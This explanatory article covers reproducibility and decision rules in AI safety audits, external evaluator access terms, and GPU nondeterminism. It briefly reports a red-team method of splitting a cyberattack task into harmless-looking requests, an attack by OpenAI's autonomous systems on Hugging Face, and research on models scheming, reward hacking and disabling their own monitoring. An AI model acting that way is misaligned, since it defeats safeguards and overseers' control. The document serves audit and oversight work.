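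Under simple acceptance, the laboratory compares the result directly with the limit. A result just below the limit passes, even though the chance that the true value is above the limit may be nearly 50%.

A guard band is a safety margin between the limit and the highest result that passes:

acceptance limit = tolerance limit − w

The tolerance limit is the threshold in the claim, and w is the width of the guard band. Laboratories often set w equal to U, the margin of error at about 95% confidence. If errors are normally distributed, the chance that a passing item's true value breaches the limit is below 2.5%. The chance is at most 5% with a narrower band of 0.83U, and at most 0.16% with a wider band of 1.5U.

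Suppose the limit is a 1% failure rate, and an auditor finds 32 failures in 4,000 independent outputs, or 0.8%. U is about 0.28 percentage points. The system passes under simple acceptance but fails with a guard band of U, which lowers the highest passing result to 0.72%.

ILAC also describes a rule with four outcomes. A result is a pass or a fail if it is further from the limit than the width of the guard band, and a "conditional pass" or "conditional fail" if it is closer. The 0.8% result would be a conditional pass. An AI auditor could report both conditional outcomes as "undecided".

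The choice of rule moves risk between the developer and the public. These are the chances that systems with different true failure rates would pass the 4,000-output audit:

| True failure rate | Simple acceptance | Guard band of U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Almost 100% | 98% |
| 0.8% | 90% | 34% |
| 1.1% | 25% | 1% |

Under simple acceptance, a system with a true failure rate of 1.1% has a one-in-four chance of passing, and the public bears that risk. The guard band almost removes the risk, but a system with a true failure rate of 0.8% would then have only a 34% chance of passing. Its developer could raise that chance to about 99% by paying for a larger test of 40,000 outputs.

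ISO/IEC 17025 requires the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before work starts, unless the specification already contains one. ILAC points out that the same measurement can pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one, so choosing the rule after seeing the 0.8% would in effect mean choosing the verdict.

The parties also need to agree on what happens after an inconclusive result. *Statistical methods*, an ISO guideline on checking whether products meet requirements, leaves that question open. If a model can stay on the market until an auditor reaches a clear verdict, its developer benefits from tests that are too small to produce one.

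### Who carries the burden of proof

A guard band can also protect the party under suspicion when the accuser carries the burden of proof. ILAC gives the example of speeding cases, where the guard band can be wide enough to make it 99.9% certain that the driver broke the limit. In doping tests, the laboratory adds the guard band to the limit instead of subtracting it, so a result slightly over the limit doesn't count against the athlete.

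There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on a developer that makes a safety claim. The developer chose to make the claim, profits from the release, and controls access to the system. But wrongly failing a model also has downsides. If the model is safer than its predecessor, a delay leaves users with the less safe one. A regulator might reasonably demand stronger proof for claims about weapons than for claims about rude language.

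The anti-doping rules also use the same guard band for every laboratory. If the band grew with a laboratory's uncertainty, less precise laboratories would catch fewer athletes. AI developers can benefit from imprecision in the same way when they report that a difference was not significant. On tests that combined images with text, OpenAI found that Astra did worse than Sol on hateful content, but described the regression as "not statistically significant".

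A significance test assumes that two models do not differ and measures how strong the evidence is against that assumption. If the result isn't significant, the models may be equally safe, or the test may have been too small. Suppose a new model fails 10% of the time and the old one failed 5%. With 100 prompts per model, a standard test at the 5% level would miss this difference about three times in four. With 1,000 prompts per model, it would miss it about once in a hundred. A developer that wants to report "no significant difference" therefore has an incentive to run a small test.

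Medical researchers have the same problem when a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than an existing one and only has to work about as well. They use a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the new treatment is worse by at least a stated margin, δ. For two AI models, the developer would have to show that

(p_new − p_old) + 1.645 × SE < δ

where p_new and p_old are the measured failure rates and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The factor 1.645 gives 95% confidence in one direction. An equivalence test also checks the other direction, to rule out that the new model is much better, but a safety claim rarely needs that.

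Suppose δ is 2 percentage points and both models fail 5% of the time. With 100 prompts per model, 1.645 × SE is about 5 points, so the new model can't pass even if the two measured rates are identical. With 1,000 prompts per model, 1.645 × SE falls to 1.6 points, and identical rates would pass. An equally safe model would still fail the test by chance about one time in three, which gives the developer a reason to test more. When a claim sets an absolute limit, such as 1%, a guard band below the limit also puts the burden on the developer.

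The margin depends on how much extra harm people are willing to accept, which statistics can't determine. A margin can also let standards slip over time. If each release may be up to 2 points worse than the last, five releases could all pass and still raise the failure rate by 10 points.

### The "similarly safe" clause in the EU Code

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) contains a comparison of this kind. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must normally bring in independent external evaluators for models that could pose large-scale risks, but not for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison can therefore determine whether anyone outside the company evaluates the model.

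Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The developer must also have no good reason, such as a known difference between the models, to expect a material increase in risk. The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks must all be "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. Lower scores count as safer because the benchmarks measure capabilities that could make a model dangerous.

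The condition needs a margin, because even two identical models would rarely meet it otherwise. On ten independent benchmarks, the new model would score above the reference on at least one by chance about 999 times in 1,000.

But "negligible margin of error" is ambiguous. It could mean that any increase must be too small to matter, or that it must be within the test's statistical error. Suppose the reference model scores 40% on a 200-question benchmark and the new model scores 46%. The 95% margin of error on the difference is almost 10 points, so the new model is similarly safe in the statistical sense. With 5,000 questions, the margin would be about 2 points, and the same increase would disqualify it. Developers already use the statistical sense elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's election integrity results as "slightly lower than Claude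 Opus 5 but within the margin of error".

The rest of Appendix 2.2 supports the stricter meaning. Developers have to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", so greater uncertainty should make the exemption harder to get. A non-inferiority test would have that effect, but the appendix specifies neither a margin nor a confidence level. Under the stricter meaning, a developer would need more than 3,200 questions for each model to show that a new model scores at most 2 points higher, even if both scored exactly 40%. It could use fewer by giving both models the same questions, because some questions are easy or hard for both.

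The Code limits how far safety can gradually slip from one model to the next because of the margin. A reference model must either have been on the market before the safety chapter came out or have gone through the full risk assessment. So a model that was spared parts of the assessment because it was "similarly safe" doesn't appear to qualify as the reference for the next one.

### Fixing the plan before the run

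A precise claim and a strict decision rule can still mislead if the tester adjusts the test after seeing results. Suppose a model's failure rate is exactly at the limit, and a single run has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. A developer that did ten independent runs and published only the best would have a 40% chance of reporting a pass. Using the results to decide when to stop can have a similar effect. If there is no real difference, a tester who checks for a significant one after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as one appears, will find one about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

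Preregistration, which is common in clinical trials, means depositing a dated plan before the run. In an AI audit, the plan would fix the test items, the number of samples for each, the grader and rubric, the decision rule, and the stopping rule, which determines when testing ends. It should also cover how to handle crashed runs and answers that the grader can't classify. The auditor might deposit the plan with a regulator instead of the developer, because a developer that saw the test items could train its model on them.

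*Best Practice* is guidance for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. It partly covers how to state a claim that a test can refute. Evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start, and if they refine the protocol between runs, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. But the guidance is mainly about tests of capability and doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards.

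Auditors sometimes have good reasons to depart from a plan. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health benchmarks 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the evaluation. For a test against an automated attacker, Anthropic removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, upgraded a grader and reran the test on four models. Preregistration allows such changes as long as the auditor publishes the original plan and explains each departure from it.

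A more serious objection is that a fixed plan prevents the probing that finds unexpected failures. Anthropic describes how Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get working cyberattacks out of Fable 5.1. In ten sessions, the testers split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps. These approaches took a lot of trial and error that nobody could have planned in advance.

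Auditors can still explore freely if they report exploratory results separately from confirmatory ones. One exploratory transcript is enough to refute a claim that a model never does something. But it is weak evidence of how often the failure happens, because the testers were searching for failures and kept the approaches that produced them.

To estimate the rate, the auditor can turn the discovery into a new claim and test it under a fixed plan. If exploration showed that harm-reduction questions drew out dangerous details about drug use, the auditor might write 500 new questions of that type and take ten samples of each. The new set should exclude the questions that led to the discovery, because they are already known to cause failures and would inflate the measured rate. Doing both stages takes longer, and an auditor with only a few days of access to the model may have to drop one.

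## Securing access, time and the right to publish

Anyone can test a model that is on sale, within the limits of the product. An auditor needs the developer's permission to test a model before release or without its safeguards. A developer can allow a thorough first test but prevent anyone from repeating it by withdrawing the model version a week later or forbidding the auditor to share the transcripts (the full records of each attempt). A second auditor's ability to check the results therefore depends heavily on the agreement the first auditor signed before testing.

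### What an auditor needs permission to do

Rerunning a test takes time and computing capacity. If an auditor wants ten attempts at each of 500 agent tasks, and each attempt takes an hour, one run requires 5,000 hours of session time. If the developer allows 20 sessions at once, that run takes more than ten days, and a second run to check repeatability extends the work to three weeks. With 200 sessions, both runs would take about two days. An agreement that grants a month of access but caps simultaneous sessions can make a rerun impractical, even if it has no explicit restriction on reruns.

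The auditor also needs the model version to stay fixed. A product name often refers to whatever version the developer is serving that day, so the auditor should ask for a dated snapshot. The developer has to keep that snapshot available, with the same system prompt and safeguards, until a second auditor has finished with it.

Control over the sampling settings is most useful when two auditors' results differ, because they can then match their temperatures and see whether the difference disappears. Some products don't allow this, such as OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model that ran at a fixed temperature. For a claim about a consumer product, the auditor should test with the settings that users get, so it may be enough for the developer to disclose them and not change them during the test.

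In the earlier example, an auditor counted 21 failures in 3,000 outputs where the developer had counted none in 300. If the developer claimed that some of the 21 were harmless, someone would have to reread the transcripts. The auditor therefore needs to keep them and have permission to share them with a second auditor, who can grade them without knowing the first verdict.

The last permission auditors need is to publish their method along with the result. A reader who learns only that the system failed 0.7% of the time can't repeat the test. The right to publish also has to apply whatever the result is. If a developer can block unfavourable reports, the published ones will make its systems look safer than they are, even if every one is accurate.

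### What the EU and the United States require

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice deals with several of these permissions, and its Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it reflects how the model behaved in the test rather than a flaw in the method, and externally valid if it is a fair guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. The appendix sets no figure for how closely a repeated result must match the first. Under the computing definition of reproducibility that Paskov and colleagues use, a developer could meet the reproducibility requirement by rerunning its own code on its own data.

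Appendix 3.4 is more concrete. Evaluators must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. In the agent example, two full runs with 20 sessions would take three of those four weeks. The Code also requires a computing budget that allows for reruns. Evaluators should get the model's reasoning, its raw scores for each possible next token, and the version with the fewest safeguards "where appropriate", which leaves the developer a good deal of discretion.

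Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent external evaluators. Besides the "similarly safe" exemption, the Code lets a developer go without external evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The appendix also forbids developers from storing or analysing evaluators' inputs and outputs without express permission. This keeps the prompts out of the developer's training data, but the evaluator may then hold the only copy of the record. An evaluator who expects a dispute might therefore permit the developer to keep a sealed copy.

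Signatories also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples will usually miss a rare failure. In the example with 21 failures in 3,000 outputs, they would include a failure only about 3% of the time, and the AI Office would need about 400 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Signatories also include external evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publication.

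Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an API or the source code, and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come from the Act, so they also cover developers that never signed the Code. The appointed experts are the closest thing in EU law to a second auditor with a legal right of access, although the AI Office decides when to appoint them.

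American rules give outside auditors much less. The June 2026 federal framework for testing new models is voluntary, as is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring annual audits, but the governor vetoed it. The law that California adopted in 2025 made large developers disclose how far third-party evaluators had taken part in their risk assessments, but a developer could comply by reporting that none had.

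### What testers agreed to before 2026

The contract between developer and tester sets the terms of access and publication where the law doesn't. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. Testers may use their results for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information, and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information includes the testers' own work product, any output of an unreleased model, and the terms of the contract. A tester bound by these terms would need permission to give transcripts to a second auditor or to tell readers what the contract restricted.

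The definition of an unreleased model can also restrict publication. It covers any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. If a tester examines an early snapshot and OpenAI changes the model before launch, that snapshot may never be released, and its outputs would then stay confidential. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then few people will still be using the model.

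OpenAI says that it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the result. It lists reports by three testing organisations that were published after such a review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, also published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. These terms don't prevent all publication, but they leave the decision with the company under test.

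Sometimes testers lack the means to repeat the work. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to be dangerous and measured how capable it became. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment for this, so outside assessors reviewed the methods and results over several weeks. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected others. A review like this can find flaws in a method, but it can't show that another team would get the same results.

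In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more equal arrangement. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, said it was comparing notes because designing test scenarios involves too many choices for any single team to explore. Because the models were public, outsiders could try similar tests, though without the relaxed safeguards or the companies' internal tools. The exchange covered a few models on one occasion, and two competitors that hold each other's results have reasons to soften their criticism.

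For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to participating developers' most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers), and to non-public information about how the developers used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers then approved which non-public information the public report could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, which helps outsiders follow trends, but they can't rerun tests on models they can't access.

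### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to employees', a practice called embedded assessment. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

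Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive such access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. The company is also working with two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

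Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under earlier, tighter terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the text. They had access only to Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, although they adjusted some wording and improved one part of their methodology in response to Anthropic's comments. Readers have to take the reviewers' word that their conclusions did not change, because even an unused veto can make a reviewer cautious.

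Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first large assessment under the new access, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

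METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by describing what Anthropic redacted. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report, and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

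The redaction rights didn't stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The reviewers had read the private version of the risk report, so their judgement is better informed than any outsider's but also harder for an outsider to check.

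### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16, 2026. Each organisation has a different task and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published the fullest terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). Transluce staff will have access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also be able to read selected tests and many past transcripts, and run some tests of their own.

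OpenAI approves the staff, pays for the computing and decides on any request for more access, while Transluce accepts no fee. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public report would leave out even the most worrying behaviour found in them. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive the complete findings. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

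Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, which puts a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting oversight, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether it would show up in the models' reasoning. Apollo Research insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

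*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the publication terms between OpenAI and Apollo Research. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule gives OpenAI some control over awkward testimony. It also helps reproducibility, because a second auditor can't rerun a conversation but can check a signed statement against later evidence.

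METR will first look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will sample checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), transcripts and monitoring records, and can set its own priorities within that run. A separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems may follow. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for those researchers, although it also plans to publish. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thought this looked much like contract work.

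He welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

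To reproduce a failure rate, an auditor needs a fixed model version and a way to rerun the test more than access to the company's Slack. Slack access is more useful for finding out which tests the company ran but didn't report. An auditor who receives only the evaluations the company selected can reproduce all of them without learning that others were left out.

### Minimum conditions and assurance levels

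The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on September 18, two months before the pilots. The letter has more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It asks companies to use evaluators that they neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with them, and that keep full editorial control. It also asks companies to embed several such organisations, let them say publicly where their conclusions differ, and protect them from lawsuits and loss of funding after unflattering findings.

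The letter asks for access to the same systems, data, tools and spaces that senior employees use for comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' data. It accepts only a time-limited process for redacting publications, restricted to intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. The time limit prevents a company from delaying a report indefinitely while it looks for material to remove. However, "intellectual property" is a broad exception, and the letter limits it only by referring to "critical interests".

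The table compares the letter with three other sets of terms on the permissions that a reproducible audit needs.

| Permission | EU Code | OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Transluce's pilot | AI Evaluator Forum's letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun tests | Computing budget must allow it | Not mentioned | Within six weeks, on a handful of models | Same tools as senior staff |
| Fix the model version | Access to the least-safeguarded version, where appropriate | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Same systems as senior staff |
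| Set sampling parameters | Access to raw outputs, where appropriate | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Same systems as senior staff |
| Keep transcripts | Developer needs permission to store its own copy | Confidential | Not mentioned; OpenAI supplies the devices | Same data as senior staff |
| Pass transcripts to a second auditor | Evaluators must protect confidential information | Only if OpenAI agrees | Complete findings go to a board committee | Not mentioned |
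| Publish method and result | Evaluators control publication, subject to confidentiality | After written approval | Yes, with redactions, but nothing on internal-only models | Yes, with limited redactions |

The row on second auditors is the weakest. Even the letter, with its many requests, doesn't mention giving the evidence to another team. Companies that embed several evaluators at once could fill this gap with little extra effort by letting each read the others' transcripts under the same duty of confidentiality. OpenAI's pilots don't seem designed for this, because each of the four assessors covers a different subject.

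Signing the letter hasn't stopped evaluators from accepting less. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed it in a personal capacity, and Transluce took the narrower pilot in November. This may be sensible, since the six-week pilot could lead to the broader assessment the two organisations plan for early 2027. Still, an evaluator that turns down poor terms gets no access, so it has little bargaining power unless the law or public pressure supports it. Transluce and METR have both begun to use AEF-1, the Forum's standard for operating conditions, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. A shared format would let readers compare the restrictions on different audits.

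The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 are another way to compare audits. A level 1 audit examines a particular system for a limited time. A level 2 audit uses more non-public information, examines the company more broadly and relies less on the company's own statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At levels 3 and 4, the auditor moves towards continuous verification.

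METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are probably closer to level 2 than to level 1, because they included interviews and internal data. Transluce's pilot is harder to place because it includes unusually sensitive material, such as raw chains of thought from an unreleased model, but covers a narrow subject for a short time. The scale also does not measure reproducibility. An auditor with deep access to a company might leave with no transcripts. A modest test of a public model could be easy for anyone to repeat if its prompts are published.

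### Redaction, delay and what outsiders can still check

Developers have real reasons to withhold evidence. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. It described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That motive is commercial, but it can also be about safety. If an audit finds that a technique speeds up AI research, publishing the technique would spread the acceleration that worried the auditor.

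Evaluators also withhold information. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* allows it to withhold details that would help someone make a weapon, as well as some of the attack prompts that got past a model's safeguards. If it published every attack prompt, developers could block those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness, and repeating the test would then wrongly suggest that they had fixed it. A second auditor would need to receive the full set of prompts under a confidentiality agreement.

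Transluce generally reports security flaws in public systems to the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both agree to a longer period and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. It decides case by case how to handle behavioural flaws such as manipulation, many of which have no specific technical fix. A binding non-disclosure agreement can override this policy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before findings are published.

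Delaying publication until the developer has fixed a failure protects users but can make the finding impossible to reproduce. If the developer repairs the model and retires the old version, a second auditor who repeats the test will see no failure and can't tell whether the first auditor was wrong or the repair worked. The developer can avoid this by keeping the old version available to auditors after the public has moved to the new one.

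In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) gives the main argument against relying on private evidence. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks much talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. She thinks the field first needs more published evidence, which would let companies learn from one another's methods and let scientists without a stake in the industry help set standards. It would also let outsiders judge the evaluators. If an evaluator investigates a company and reports only an overall verdict, outsiders cannot tell whether the investigation was careful or too friendly to the company.

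She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable and that her own side falls short. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and code. She thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she can. That is a reasonable standard for investigating one incident, but it is lower than the standard for a reproducible test, because a reader who can follow the reasoning still can't rerun the analysis.

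The main measurement in METR's assessment of Anthropic uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports an estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A second team might therefore reach a noticeably different figure from the same data without making an error. To find out why, it would need the data and a record of METR's choices. To check the conclusions about risk, it would also need the redacted evidence.

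Auditors can partly remedy redactions by telling readers which conclusions they affect. METR (2026) did this in March, when it read the unredacted sabotage risk report for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, judged the redactions against four criteria and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on private evidence. Readers then know which conclusions to treat with more caution. They still have to trust METR's opinion that the hidden evidence supports those conclusions, but a second evaluator with the same access could test that opinion without making the evidence public.

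Access alone doesn't produce evidence that others can use. EconoTimes cited Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An auditor embedded at a company may learn a great deal from 15 interviews, but a second auditor who interviews the same people three months later will hear different answers, partly because the company will have changed. Embedded auditors can address this by turning what they learn into tests. If an engineer mentions that a model sometimes disables its own monitoring, the auditor can write tasks that give it the chance to do so, keep the model version and sampling settings constant, and count how often it happens. The next team could then rerun those tasks without interviewing the engineer.

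## Why identical requests give different outputs

On most services, identical requests sometimes get different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the top-scoring token. This happens because the scores change slightly from one run to the next, usually starting in the last digits of a sum.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers store most fractions only approximately. Many language models run in BF16, a format that spends 16 bits on each number and keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2 it can represent only steps of about 0.0078, so the computer has to round each result to the nearest step. The order of the additions can then change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with three numbers:

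| Order of addition | After the first addition | Final result in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0078 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1 | 1 |

The exact answer is 1.0043. Neither small number is big enough to change the total from 1 by itself, but their sum is just big enough to make it round up. In FP32, which uses 32 bits, both orders give the same result here, though not for every sum.

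A language model's scores depend on many sums, some with thousands of terms. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, often split a long sum into pieces, add up the pieces in parallel and combine the subtotals. How they split it can depend on how busy the server is. A server processes requests from many users together, in a batch, because this is faster. A large batch has enough work for each of the chip's cores to handle whole sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software divides each sum among several of them. The order of additions for the same request can therefore differ between busy and quiet times.

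*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identified changes in batch size as the main reason that hosted models vary at temperature 0. A common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also gave, was that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab tested that explanation by multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and got identical results every time. But when it computed one row of a product alone and then as part of a full batch, the values for that row differed.

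The size of the batch in which a server processes a request affects the arithmetic behind the reply, though the content of other users' requests does not. A server that received the same set of requests again would repeat its answers exactly. An outside auditor can't see or control the batch size, so the variation looks random.

Most of these tiny changes have no effect, because the top token is well ahead of the rest. When the top two tokens are close, a tiny change can reverse their order. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word. Every later token depends on the text before it, so the two answers can then diverge further.

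Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how common near-ties are. In 2.6 million token choices by three small models, the top token was at most about a tenth more likely than the runner-up roughly 1% of the time. That sounds rare, but an answer contains many tokens. If rounding has a chance *p* of changing any one token, the chance that it changes at least one token in an answer of *L* tokens is

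1 − (1 − p)^L

Measurements by Cooper and colleagues suggest that, for BF16 on two different types of GPU, the chance *p* of diverging at each token is roughly 0.2% even for the model with the fewest near-ties. A 100-token answer would then have an 18% chance of diverging, and a 1,000-token answer an 86% chance. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, so their outputs will almost always diverge somewhere.

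### Hardware, precision and hidden changes

Two auditors who run the same downloadable model on their own equipment can also get different outputs because of their hardware. Different GPU types split sums differently even when the batch is the same, and the circuits that multiply matrices round in undocumented ways that vary between chip generations. Cooper and colleagues ran their three models at temperature 0 on four sets of mathematics and science questions, using three types of NVIDIA chip. Depending on the model and the question set, the text generated for 31% to 100% of the problems differed between at least two chip types. On a single type of chip, up to 25% of comparisons between repeated runs showed different text, because the requests were processed in different batches.

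Outputs with different wording can still reach the same final answer, so Yuan and colleagues also measured accuracy. They ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two and four), and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these set-ups, in percentage points, on AIME'24 (30 competition problems) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems).

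| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The study's headline figure, "up to 9% variation in accuracy", comes from the 9.15, which is a standard deviation, so the gap between two particular set-ups can be much larger. Under the 2.8 rule in ISO 5725, two laboratories that each ran this model once could differ by about 26 points without either having made a mistake. The variation is partly due to the small size of the test, since each AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was only about 1 point, although more than 90% of its answers diverged at some point in the text.

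Averaging over several samples also reduced the variation between set-ups. When Yuan and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7 and averaged 16 attempts at each AIME'24 problem, this model's standard deviation across six set-ups was 1.7 points. With 64 attempts, it was 0.4. An auditor who chooses temperature 0 and a single attempt for reproducibility may therefore get a less reproducible score than one who averages repeated samples.

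Higher precision makes divergence rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Cooper and colleagues found that the frequency of token changes is proportional to the rounding noise, so ten times less noise means about ten times fewer changes, with no point at which they stop. Yuan and colleagues report that full FP32 takes twice the memory and running time of BF16, which is why few services use it.

Mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest, can magnify a rounding difference. Such a model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If two experts have nearly equal routing scores, a tiny change can send the token to a different one, which changes the later calculations by far more than a rounding error. Some implementations also limit how many tokens an expert processes from one batch, and other users' tokens can use up that limit.

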